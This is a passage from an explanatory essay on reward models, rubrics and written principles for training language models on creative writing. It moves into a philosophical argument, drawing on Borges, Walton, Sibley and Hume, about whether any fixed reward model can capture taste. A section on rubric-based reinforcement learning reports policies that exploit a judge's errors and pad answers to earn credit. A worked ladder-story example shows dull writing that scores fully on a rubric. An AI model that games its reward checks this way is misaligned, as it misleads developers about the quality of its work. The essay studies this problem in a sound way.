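Much of the lost variety seems to remain available in the model. To recover it, Zhang and colleagues use Verbalized Sampling, a prompt that asks the model for several responses and their probabilities. They report that in creative writing, this raised diversity to 1.6–2.1 times the level from asking directly.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other prompts. In one, they told the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery, and in another, to work out the obvious metaphor and then avoid it. All five prompts increased the spread of the embeddings. With the poet and avoidance prompts, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0. That increase could easily be due to chance, and the researchers didn't test whether the new metaphors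 were any good.

Training can also directly reward outputs that differ from others. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) measured how much each training story differed from other stories for the same prompt. They gave unusual stories more weight in DPO and a related method, so the policy learned most from stories that were both preferred and unusual. Their best 8-billion-parameter model produced stories about as varied as a human-written dataset, with quality close to that of leading models such as GPT-4o.

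This method gets around the limit on single-response scores by using information about the other stories in the set. But it needs a measure of difference, and one based on embeddings can count a change of setting or vocabulary as variety even when the plot stays the same. The storytelling policy that Li and colleagues trained shows why developers should measure variety separately. Its evaluators compared individual stories and rated their coherence, creativity and engagement, so a policy that used the same excellent twist in every story could have done just as well.

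## Rubrics and written principles

If a reward model overrates responses that end with a striking image, developers can't find that mistake in its parameters and remove it. They can only collect more comparisons and retrain the model. Alternatively, they can state the standard in a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for grading a response. Anyone who reads the rubric can see what earns credit.

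Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe how to train on one. For each prompt, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria, using a reference answer as a guide to what an expert would want. During training, an LLM judge marks each criterion as met or unmet. If $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight, the reward is

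$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A response that meets every criterion gets a reward of 1. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria, which are about avoiding a common mistake, have a weight of 0.9.

The researchers also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one grade from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, which they found could be brittle. Using one generic rubric for every prompt worked worse than using a separate rubric for each.

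### A rubric for the ladder story

Suppose a developer writes the following rubric for the story about the man returning a ladder, using Gunjal and colleagues' weights.

| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A man drives a long way to return a ladder to an estranged friend | Essential | 1.0 |
| His feelings about the friend change | Essential | 1.0 |
| The reader learns what the quarrel was about | Important | 0.7 |
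| Each scene has a concrete sensory detail | Important | 0.7 |
| The ladder stands for something more than a ladder | Important | 0.7 |
| The last line returns to an image from the first | Optional | 0.3 |
| The story does not state a moral | Pitfall | 0.9 |

Here is a story that meets all seven criteria:

Tom tied the red ladder to his car and drove four hundred kilometres to Paul's house. They had quarrelled about money three years earlier and had not spoken since. The car smelled of old coffee. Tom was angry at first, but less so once he thought of the ladder as a bridge between them. At Paul's house the gravel was wet and cold. Tom leaned the ladder against the wall, forgave Paul, and drove home without it.

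The story is dull, but it earns all 5.3 points. Suppose a much better version never explains the quarrel and ends on a new image. It loses 0.7 points for the first and 0.3 for the second, so its reward is $4.3/5.3=0.81$.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that summing points can give the same reward to responses that meet different criteria. For example, a version in which the man's feelings never change also gets 0.81, because the criterion it fails is worth 1.0.

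The developer could add a pitfall criterion, "The story is not dull", with a weight of 0.9. The dull story would then get $5.3/6.2=0.85$ and the better one $5.2/6.2=0.84$, so the dull story would still win. The new criterion would need a weight above 1.0 to reverse the order, and judges would have to agree on what counts as dull.

Some rubrics exclude originality on purpose. A story-grading prompt in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) tells the judge not to lower scores because a story is "simple, conventional, or unoriginal". This makes sense for measuring other qualities separately, but training a policy on those grades would not reward originality. WritingPreferenceBench's annotators, by contrast, used a scoring guide that ranked predictable writing below original writing.

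A judge that gives one overall grade could mark down a dull story even if the rubric has no criterion for dullness. But then part of the standard would again be stored in the judge's parameters, where nobody can read it.

### Why developers use rubrics

A writer who loses 0.7 points because a story doesn't explain a quarrel can object that the story depends on leaving it unexplained. If the developer agrees, she can delete the criterion. If they had only an overall score of 0.81, neither would know what to dispute. Users can also change a rubric for a particular task. For example, someone who wants a terrible toast for a comic sketch can add a criterion that rewards stock phrases, without collecting thousands of new comparisons.

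People who know nothing about training models can also help write the standard. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) describe a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The participants submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

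Rubrics can also make judges more accurate. Gunjal and colleagues tested judges on pairs of answers, one doctor-approved and one deliberately altered. Judges of every size chose the approved answer more often with a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most. Policies trained with rubrics scored up to 31 percent higher, in relative terms, on the medical benchmark HealthBench than policies trained on a judge's grades without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, they scored up to 7 percent higher.

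However, a readable rubric may not be the standard its author actually uses. The criteria written by Lin and colleagues' experts usually made a model worse at predicting those experts' scores. Reading a rubric also doesn't show whether the judge applied it correctly.

### Written checks and a learned score

Developers can use written criteria for the parts of a request that are easy to check and a reward model for the rest. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for creative writing in Chinese in *RLMR*. They trained the reward model, a Bradley–Terry classifier, on 200,000 samples, each with a prompt, two responses and a person's choice between them. A separate language model turned the explicit constraints in a request, such as a word limit or a required phrase, into a checklist. A response passed only if it met every item, because the researchers think writing that meets only some of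 its constraints is as unusable as writing that meets none.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several responses to the same prompt. It makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If a response fails the checklist, RLMR subtracts a penalty large enough to put its reward below the average.

Suppose three responses score 7, 8 and 4 for writing, and only the one that scored 8 breaks a constraint. If the penalty is $\delta$, the new average is $(19-\delta)/3$. To put the failed response at least one point below it, the penalty must satisfy

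$$8-\delta\le\frac{19-\delta}{3}-1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\delta\ge4$$

With a penalty of 4, the scores become 7, 4 and 4, which average 5. Only the first response becomes more likely under the policy. The third meets every constraint, but it also becomes less likely because it is weak.

The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter policy on WritingBench, where Claude 4 Sonnet scored the writing, and IFEval, which measures how often responses follow checkable instructions.

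| Reward used in training | WritingBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 83.4% |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 80.4% |
| Constraint checks only | 5.73 | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 86.7% |

Training on the checks alone made the writing worse. Training on the writing score alone made responses less likely to follow instructions and much longer, averaging over 1,400 tokens.

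People also compared responses to 200 prompts. They preferred RLMR's responses to those from the policy trained only on the writing score 45.5 percent of the time, and to those from the policy trained on the average 33.5 percent of the time. The paper's abstract gives a much higher win rate, 72.75 percent. That can't come from a single comparison on 200 prompts, because it would mean 145.5 wins, but it would fit the share of all 400 comparisons that RLMR won or tied. If so, RLMR had a clear but moderate lead, with 158 wins and 109 losses.

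A text can meet its constraints and still be poor. In one example, a doctor wanted to reply to a patient's thank-you letter using set opening and closing sentences. The policy trained on the average included both, but its letter read like a template and scored 2 out of 5. The policy trained only on the writing score left out the required opening, but its letter was warmer and scored 3. RLMR's letter included both sentences and scored 4.

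### Meeting the criteria without the quality

The most direct evidence that policies learn to satisfy a rubric's wording without improving comes from medicine and science rather than fiction. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated two possible causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The judge may credit criteria that a response doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important.

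To measure the judge's mistakes, the researchers looked at the criteria for which a policy had newly earned credit in the last 25 training steps. They calculated the share of that credit, by weight, that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent. A common mistake was to credit a two-part criterion when the response met only one part.

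These results cast some doubt on Gunjal and colleagues' gains on HealthBench, because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation. Their policies may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. This can't explain the gains on the multiple-choice test, where the right answers are known.

A stronger judge didn't make up for what the rubrics left out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare medical answers from the original model and the policy trained with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when it didn't. On 7-point scales, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 points lower for conciseness and 0.85 points lower for accuracy.

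The researchers suggest that this happened because 90.2 percent of the weight in the rubrics they analysed went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6 percent to being correct or leaving something out. A policy could therefore score higher by adding material, as the dull ladder story did by mentioning the smell of coffee. The analysis doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the decline. No person compared the answers, and the panel may be biased towards shorter ones.

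Rubric scores from people can also favour what is easy to mark. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three Korean literature students graded 24 essays by language models and 6 by students. The models' essays averaged 18.35 points higher on a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria and did better on formal features and organization. The students' essays had the highest or joint-highest average on both creativity criteria and on natural phrasing, where the graders agreed only weakly. Nobody had trained the models on this rubric, so the gap comes from what the rubric counts, not from a policy exploiting it. The sample is very small.

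*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a policy to exploit any one of them. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training starts, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the policy's errors. Dropping criteria can't help with a quality the rubric never included, so for the dull story the developer would need one of the other two methods, which change the rubric.

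### Different judges, different verdicts

Different judges can interpret the same criterion differently. Researchers studied this in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. In one stage, a language model decides which of two responses better follows a principle, and its choices become training data. The same principles apply to many requests, unlike a rubric written for one prompt.

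The researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models. They used five open-weight models to judge whether responses from 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the models' judgments were split in more than half the conversations. For two of those rules, including one requiring a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they were split in more than 85 percent.

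One differing answer breaks unanimity, so these figures overstate the disagreement. If four of five models give the same answer, six of the ten pairs still agree. Some disagreements may also be about whether a rule applies, because the models had to answer yes or no even if the response was a cake recipe and the rule was about benefiting humanity.

To measure the size of the disagreement, He and colleagues used entropy:

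$$D=-\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

Here $P(y)$ is the share of judges who give verdict $y$. Entropy is 0 when all the judges agree, 0.72 when four of five agree, and 1 when they split evenly.

Courts reduce disagreement about laws partly by following shared methods of interpretation. He et al. imitated this by telling all five models to use the same strategy, such as reading a rule narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. They tried 12 strategies on the five rules with the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. For each rule, entropy was at or near its highest without a strategy, so the instructions generally helped. Many strategies reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

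The researchers also had language models rewrite five rules, then had one model, Qwen2.5-32B, apply each version under all 12 strategies. The table paraphrases the rules and gives their average entropy.

| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and similar rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
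| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The average would be 0.413 if one of the 12 readings differed from the other 11 in every conversation, and 0.016 if this happened in about 4 percent of conversations.

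This is a large improvement, but the first three rewrites turn a duty into a prohibition. A cake recipe, for example, doesn't oppose torture, but it clearly doesn't condone it either, so the readings may agree more because the new rule requires less. Most of the seven people who reviewed the rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent verdicts don't guarantee that a rule does what its author intended.

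Different models might also still disagree about the rewritten rules. When Qwen2.5-32B used different strategies to apply a rule about recognizing a right to equality, the entropy was at most 0.029. Yet this was the other rule on which the five models failed to agree in more than 85 percent of conversations.

More capable models also disagree about longer documents. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. They generated over 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with the document. Claude flagged 48.1 percent of the responses as problematic, o3 35.5 percent and Gemini 36.5 percent.

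Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5 to 76.8 percent of responses. If each judge had flagged the same share of responses at random, pairs would have agreed on about 51 to 54 percent. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among several judges, was 0.42. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so agreement on ordinary requests is probably higher.

Human experts also disagree when they apply written criteria to stories. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists results from an earlier study in which experts gave stories a pass or fail on several aspects of craft. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.39 for both structure and pacing, and 0.27 for coherence.

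### What more text can fix

Written criteria can omit something important, conflict with one another, or use words with several reasonable readings. If a judge gives credit for meeting only half of a two-part criterion, the error is the judge's, because the criterion is clear and a better judge would apply it correctly.

Adding text can fix an omission once someone has noticed it. Zhang and colleagues found one in responses to a user in danger who asked how to build tools for self-defence. OpenAI's models all refused to explain how to make firearms from household items, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect herself. The judges found every response compliant because the document didn't distinguish helpful refusals from unhelpful ones. A sentence saying that refusals should offer safe alternatives would fix this.

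Finding every omission in a rubric is harder. Mahmoud and colleagues note that it is easier to list what an answer should include than all the ways it can go wrong. Once a rubric penalizes dullness, for example, a policy might learn to write lively stories that make no sense. *EvoRubric* (2026) has a language model propose new criteria during training, with instructions to return an empty list if the existing ones are comprehensive. The rubric's coverage then depends on which omissions that model identifies.

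Developers can settle a conflict between written criteria by specifying which one takes priority. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user asked a model to rewrite her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini judged the refusal compliant because the Model Spec lets a model push back against requests that harm the user's interests. Claude judged it non-compliant because the Model Spec allows users to have their own material transformed. OpenAI could add a sentence on which principle takes priority in such cases.

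In fiction, the right priority between two criteria often varies from story to story. For example, the criterion "The reader learns what the quarrel was about" conflicts with "The story leaves the most important thing unsaid". Putting clarity first might suit a story for small children but ruin one for adults. The developer can add conditions for different audiences, but each condition brings new cases to decide. If she has no view about which quality matters more, any priority rule she writes will add a preference she didn't have.

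More text can reduce ambiguity, but it can also change what a criterion measures. Another user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided one. The judge o3 found no false statements and accepted the curriculum. Claude judged that it violated the requirement to be factually accurate because it left out well-established theories. A definition of accuracy that covered misleading omissions would settle this case, though judges could still disagree about which omissions mislead.

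Literary criteria are harder to define precisely without changing their meaning. If judges disagree about whether an image is fresh, the developer could define a fresh image as one that isn't on a list of a thousand common comparisons. Judges would then agree almost every time, but a policy could pass with a meaningless comparison that isn't on the list. Examples of fresh and stale images would preserve more of the original meaning, but judges would still have to decide which examples a new image resembles.

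## Whether openness to interpretation prevents full specification

Developers who can't define a fresh image may only need a better definition or more examples. A more pessimistic view is that no definition and no fixed function could ever be enough, because both texts and standards need interpreting. The argument for this view has four premises:

1. How good an open-ended text is depends on how people read it.
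2. A text and any finite statement of its context allow more than one reasonable reading.
3. No finite rule picks the right reading in every case.
4. A fixed reward model gives one score to each text and stated context.

The conclusion is that there are some preferences no fixed reward model can capture, however much data its developers collect. Premise 4 is true of most reward models, but not of those that predict a range of scores. The other premises rest on older arguments from aesthetics, law and the philosophy of language.

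### One text with two authors

The best-known case for premise 1 comes from Borges's short story *Pierre Menard, Author of Don Quixote*. Menard, a fictional French writer of the early twentieth century, sets out to write *Don Quixote*. He wants to produce pages that match those of Cervantes word for word, but without copying them, and he finishes two chapters and part of a third.

The narrator of Borges's "Pierre Menard, Author of the Quixote" compares Cervantes's and Menard's versions of a passage that calls history the mother of truth. The wording is the same in both, but he reads Cervantes's as conventional praise of history. Because Menard was a contemporary of the pragmatist philosopher William James, the narrator reads his as the astounding idea that historical truth is whatever people think took place. He also finds Menard's Spanish archaic and affected, while Cervantes writes easily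 in the ordinary Spanish of his day.

A reward model that received only the passage would have to score both versions the same, but the narrator thinks Menard's is far richer. Philosophers take the point seriously, even though Borges is joking and the narrator is a devoted friend who might admire anything Menard wrote. According to *Constructive thoughts on Pierre Menard*, the story supports one of the most prominent arguments for contextualism, the view that an artwork's aesthetic properties depend partly on its history and cultural setting. The experiments that put different labels on identical texts showed that real readers also respond to authorship.

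The dull ladder story that met every criterion in its rubric has only one author, but its quality also depends on how it is read. Read sincerely, it is lifeless, and the line about the ladder as a bridge between the friends is a cliché. That line is the best joke in the story, which is fairly funny, if it is read as a parody of fiction written to satisfy a rubric.

The philosopher Kendall Walton attributed such differences to the category in which people place a work. In his 1970 article "Categories of Art", quoted in Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression* (2020), he imagined a society that has no paintings but makes "guernicas". These have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but each is moulded in a different relief. People who know paintings find Picasso's work violent and dynamic, and ignore its flatness because they expect paintings to be flat. Members of the other society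 would notice the flatness above all, and might find the same object cold, lifeless or restful.

Walton's account supports premise 1 but causes trouble for the rest of the argument, because he thinks that some categories are correct. In *Aesthetic Properties*, he returned to his 1970 article about fifty years later and held that works have the aesthetic properties people perceive in them when perceiving them correctly. He also accepted that something similar applies to literature, since a reader can experience a text as a detective story or as being in Hemingway's style. The 1970 article gave four considerations that help make a category correct: the work has many of the category's usual features, it comes off better when perceived in that category, its maker intended people to perceive it that way, and the maker's society recognized the category.

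For text from a language model, the maker's intention is the doubtful item on this list. Savcic uses Walton's account to argue that people can't evaluate images from AICAN, an AI art generator, the way they evaluate human artworks, because the images lack external properties that correct categorization requires. A chatbot's user can supply part of what is missing. If she asked for a parody, she intended the ladder story as one, whether or not the language model had any intention.

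Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin denied that Menard wrote a new work. Goodman identified a literary work with its text, which would mean Menard produced another copy of Cervantes's novel, though he may have inspired a new interpretation of it. Davies (1991) objects to this view in *Works, Texts, and Contexts* and distinguishes works by the acts that produce them. If an author composes at a keyboard linked to several printers, the printouts are all copies of one work, but if two poets in the same room independently write the same short poem, they have written two works.

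A developer doesn't need to decide whether the two versions are one work or two. Even if Goodman and Elgin are right, a reader may enjoy one interpretation of a text more than another, so premise 1 still holds. But Borges's narrator can tell the versions apart once he knows who wrote the passage and when. A reward model given the same facts could score the versions differently.

### Several readings and one value

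Facts about the author and the occasion rarely reduce a text to one reading. In ending A of the ladder story, the man may drive home because he is too proud to knock or because he wants to spare his friend an awkward meeting. A developer could add a sentence that settles the question, but the writer may have left it open on purpose.

Premise 2 is therefore plausible, but a text with several readings can still have a single value. Suppose readers would rate the ending 5 if it were plainly about pride, and 5 if it were plainly about tact. They rate the actual ending 8 because they can't decide which it is about. Averaging the ratings for the two plain versions would give 5 and miss what readers like about the ending. A reward model can still give it an 8, because the score applies to the whole text, including its ambiguity. Borges's narrator similarly defends Menard's version against detractors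 who call it more ambiguous, replying that "ambiguity is a richness."

The dull story's rating does depend on how it is read. Readers might rate it 2 as a sincere story and 7 as a parody. A reward model could return both scores along with the probability of each reading, which would make premise 4 false. The developer could then use the score that matches the request. If nobody knows which reading the user has in mind, the reward model has to guess, and the earlier bound on errors from guessing the context also applies here.

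Scoring each reading separately requires a list of readings, but critics keep finding new ones, so the list could be incomplete. Missing readings would matter a great deal for *Don Quixote*, but less for a limerick about a colleague's retirement.

### Where rules run out

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945 to describe concepts for which no definition covers every possible case. Suppose an animal looks and behaves like a cat but grows to a gigantic size. People could call it a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties, and the ordinary meaning of "cat" doesn't determine which is right. *Open Texture and Analyticity* explains that whether the word applies in such new cases is an open question. In *Open Texture*, Margalit summarizes the reason as people's inability to foresee every situation in which they might have to apply the word.

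Open texture could mean that a word's meaning leaves some cases unsettled, or only that nobody has foreseen them. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's Open Texture* criticizes Waismann for failing to separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. If the meaning of "fresh" settles whether an unforeseen image is fresh, a reward model could get the answer right; otherwise, there is no right answer to find.

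The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes his view that a rule has a core of clear cases and a fringe of vague ones. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but may or may not cover bicycles. In the fringe, a judge has to make "a fresh choice between open alternatives". Rules for interpreting rules can reduce the uncertainty but can't remove it, because they also use general words that need interpreting. The language models that disagreed about Anthropic's principles had a similar problem, and shared instructions for interpreting the principles only partly solved it.

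Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) extends the problem to arithmetic. A teacher trains a pupil to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8, and the pupil continues it correctly up to 1,000. He then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and believes he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers fit both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1,000 and then add 4". The teacher can explain the rule in words, but the pupil could misunderstand those too.

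Comparisons of texts can also fit more than one rule. The reader who always chose endings that were both short and reticent could have been following a rule to prefer short endings or a rule to prefer reticent ones. Wittgenstein still thought that people can follow rules. He argued that there must be a way of following a rule that doesn't involve interpreting it. People act as they were trained to, and they usually agree.

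Aesthetic words may resist rules even more than "cat" or "vehicle" does. Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, contrasts them with words such as "intelligent". Being good at chess can count only in favour of calling someone intelligent, and enough abilities of this kind put the matter beyond doubt. But regular metre gives one poem strength and makes another monotonous, and pale colours and slim lines are typical of both delicate and insipid things. Sibley argues that no set of features that people can recognize without aesthetic taste can guarantee that a vase is delicate or a poem moving.

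Sibley allows that plain descriptions can rule out some aesthetic terms. A painting that consists only of a few pale blue and grey bars on a fawn background can't be garish. By the same reasoning, a rubric could list features that rule out certain faults, but no list of features would guarantee that a story is moving.

### A table of every possible text

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and writes texts of exactly 1,000 tokens. The number of texts it could write is

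$$100{,}000^{1000}=10^{5000}$$

Allowing shorter texts barely changes this number, which is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe but still finite. If developers also limit the length of the stated context, the number of combinations of text and context is finite too. A table could then record how good each text is in its stated context, wherever there is a fact about that. The table would be a fixed function that is right about every text it scores.

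Nobody could build the table, but it could exist in principle, which shows that premise 3 is ambiguous. A "finite rule" could mean a set of conditions that people can write down and follow. Sibley may be right that no such rule exists for "moving", but a reward model doesn't need one. A "finite rule" could also mean any fixed function. The table is such a function, so premise 3 is false in this sense wherever the text and its stated context determine the right reading.

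An aesthetic quality can depend on other features in a fixed way even if nobody can state how, and Sibley's own account allows for this. He holds that aesthetic qualities ultimately depend on features that people can recognize without taste, such as a poem's metre. If one poem is powerful and another isn't, some other difference between them must explain it. Walton would add that the difference may lie in their history.

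The argument therefore faces a dilemma. If a text and its stated context determine how good the text is, some fixed function gives the correct score. If they don't, there may be no fact about how good the text is, as with the reader who has no preference between an elegy and a ballad. A reward model that scores one higher then implies a preference that the reader doesn't have, but it hasn't failed to capture a real one. Or the answer may depend on something unstated, such as whether Cervantes or Menard wrote the passage. That is a good reason to give the reward model more information, but it doesn't show that no fixed function could use it.

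### Learning from examples

A perfect table helps developers only if they can learn a good approximation to it. People learn taste without a complete set of rules. Sibley thought examples were crucial for learning aesthetic words, even though nobody can extract sufficient conditions from them. Walton says people learn to perceive works in a category through exposure to other works in it. They then often do so automatically, and they don't need to know any art history.

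Reward models also learn from examples, but they may not learn what a person with taste learns. Sibley described someone without taste who studies enough cases to make useful generalizations. This person might often say the right thing by shrewd guessing, but a slight change in the object could make his guess wrong. Similarly, a reward model can predict people's preferences between ordinary pairs of outputs, then give a policy misleading scores once the policy's writing has changed.

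Sibley (2001) concluded in *Aesthetic and Non‐Aesthetic* that nobody can verify aesthetic judgments mechanically or by appeal to rules. If so, developers can't check a reward model's aesthetic scores against a list of features. They need people to judge those scores, especially for texts unlike those in the model's training data.

People have to interpret texts and criteria too, yet they often agree. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, expert writers agreed with one another far more often than general readers did about the same kind of passage, so openness to interpretation alone can't explain the general readers' disagreement. The experts' shared training may have helped them agree, as Wittgenstein's account would suggest, but they may also have read more carefully.

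### Hume's true judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume accepted that beauty is a matter of feeling but argued that some people's judgments are better than others'. His standard was the joint verdict of "true judges", critics with good sense and delicate taste who have practised, compared many works and freed themselves from prejudice.

Hume illustrated delicacy of taste with an anecdote from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask, and one detects leather while the other detects iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the cask and finds a key on a leather strap. A developer could test labelers similarly by changing a word in a good poem and seeing who notices that something is wrong.

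If Hume is right, there is a standard for a reward model to learn even when most readers disagree, and the hard part is choosing the labelers. Developers who choose people for liking the right poems have already assumed the standard they hoped to discover. They could avoid this circularity by testing perception, as in Hume's story of a taster who detects leather in wine and is proved right when a key on a leather thong is found in the cask. But someone who can detect the leather may still be a poor judge of whether the wine is good.

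Hume admitted that even good judges will differ. He wrote that a reader's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. He thought it useless to look for a standard to decide between such preferences, and he said much the same about some differences between countries and periods. A panel of true judges could therefore rule out many bad poems and still leave several good ones unranked.

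The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* gives Immanuel Kant's two necessary conditions for a judgment of taste, subjectivity and universality. Someone who calls a poem beautiful is responding to her own pleasure, but she also claims that other people ought to agree. By contrast, a labeler who clicks on ending A may mean only that she enjoyed it more. She could enjoy a predictable romance more than a tragedy and still think the tragedy is better. Developers who want Hume's standard should ask which text is better, and those who want to please a particular user should ask which one that user would rather read.

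### Principles and decided cases

Courts fill in vague rules by deciding cases that later courts treat as precedents. Caputo proposes that AI developers do something similar. A constitution can require a model to be fair, but the model learns what "fair" means from its training data, and developers can't easily predict how it will apply the word to a new situation. Decided cases would make the requirement more definite.

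Caputo builds on work by a team at the University of Washington, with whom he has since begun to collaborate. The team collected legal questions from a Reddit forum and existing case studies, and asked legal experts what would change their view of the best response. A language model then wrote variations on the cases, for example by changing a person's age, and members of the public judged responses to these variations. When Caputo wrote, nobody had used this approach to train a language model.

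Caputo proposes that people first choose principles. A language model would then generate difficult cases for each principle, and people would decide them and give reasons. People with different principles might still reach the same decision, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement". For example, readers might agree that an image is fresh in one poem and stale in another without agreeing on a definition of freshness.

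Decided cases don't remove the need for interpretation. Caputo reports that Sunstein concedes everything is similar to everything else in infinitely many ways, so people need some theory of which similarities matter. In Hart's example, a father takes off his hat before entering church to show his son how to behave, but the boy can't tell from this alone which features of the act to copy. Caputo considers giving a model enough cases to work out the important similarities itself, but warns that these might have to cover almost every possible situation, which wouldn't be feasible.

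Sibley's distinction suggests that precedents will help with some criteria more than others. He says that people can always extract from clear decided cases the features that were sufficient for a word such as "discourteous" to apply, but that they can't do this for aesthetic words. Precedents should therefore be more useful for judging whether a wedding toast insults the bride than whether it is moving. Precedents might still help a reward model imitate people's judgments of what is moving, but developers would be less able to predict the model's answer to a new case. Caputo says experiments are needed to find out which of his proposals would improve alignment.

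### When new works change the standard

The table of every possible text already contains any new text, but each entry records how good a text is by the standards of a particular time. *Moby-Dick* sold poorly after its publication in 1851, and its reputation rose only in the twentieth century. A score that matched the first readers' opinions of the novel would have been wrong for many readers of the same text a hundred years later.

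T. S. Eliot gave one explanation of such changes in *Tradition and the Individual Talent* (1919). He argued that existing works form an order, and that a really new work alters the whole order slightly, including the relations between older works. The long digressions in *Moby-Dick*, for instance, may look less like faults to readers who know later experimental novels.

In his *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant explained why nobody can derive the new standard from the old one. He defined genius as a talent for producing something for which no definite rule can be given. Because nonsense can be original too, the work must also serve as a model by which others can judge. The standard it sets can't be stated as a formula, so later artists have to draw it from the work itself.

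This gives a better argument against a fixed reward model than the four premises do. It holds even if every text has a right reading, because it assumes only that readers' standards change in response to works that didn't exist when developers trained the model. If they do, a model fixed on past judgments will go out of date.

The function could take another input, a description of what readers have read. That would be enough if new works affected readers predictably, for instance if readers always tired of whatever became common. But if a new work leads readers to value something they used to consider a fault, the function would have to predict that change from judgments made before it. A table of all future preferences might exist in principle, but developers can't train on choices nobody has made yet.

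How much this matters depends on how quickly standards change. Suppose a reward model agrees with readers on every pair of texts at first, but each year 5 percent of readers' verdicts reverse at random. Some verdicts will later reverse back, so after $t$ years the model's accuracy is

$$\frac{1+(1-2\times0.05)^t}{2}=\frac{1+0.9^t}{2}$$

The model's accuracy is 95 percent after one year, 80 percent after five and 67 percent after ten. Retraining it perfectly every year would keep its accuracy at 95 percent or higher.

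The 5 percent figure is invented, and real changes in taste aren't random. Standards for retirement limericks may hardly change in a decade, while standards for experimental fiction can shift with a few influential books. A reward model could therefore stay accurate on average but be badly out of date on new kinds of writing.

Retraining lets a reward model follow changes in taste after they have happened. It helps much less when a new kind of story first appears, because the existing reward model may score it low. A policy trained on those scores will rarely write such stories, so labelers won't see them, and the next round of comparisons won't show that readers could have come to like them. To avoid this, developers need to add texts to the comparisons that the current reward model didn't select, such as new work by human writers.

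Human critics also reject new work that later readers admire, but there are many critics with different tastes. If 20 magazine editors each have an independent 10 percent chance of accepting a strange story, the chance that at least one accepts it is $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88 percent. If all 20 rely on the same reward model and it scores the story too low, none of them will publish it. Reading the story may also change an editor's idea of what a story can be, whereas scoring it doesn't change a reward model's parameters.

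Retraining also cannot show whether a change in taste is an improvement. If millions of people read stories from one policy, those stories may shape what they like. A reward model trained on their new choices would then learn a taste that the previous reward model helped to create. It might predict their choices very well, but by Hume's standard the readers may not have compared enough other work to be good judges.

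### Telling three kinds of limit apart

A reward model's score can be unreliable because there is no fact about which text is better, because the data don't show which is better, or because the model lacks a necessary input. The table gives an example of each.

| Limit | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
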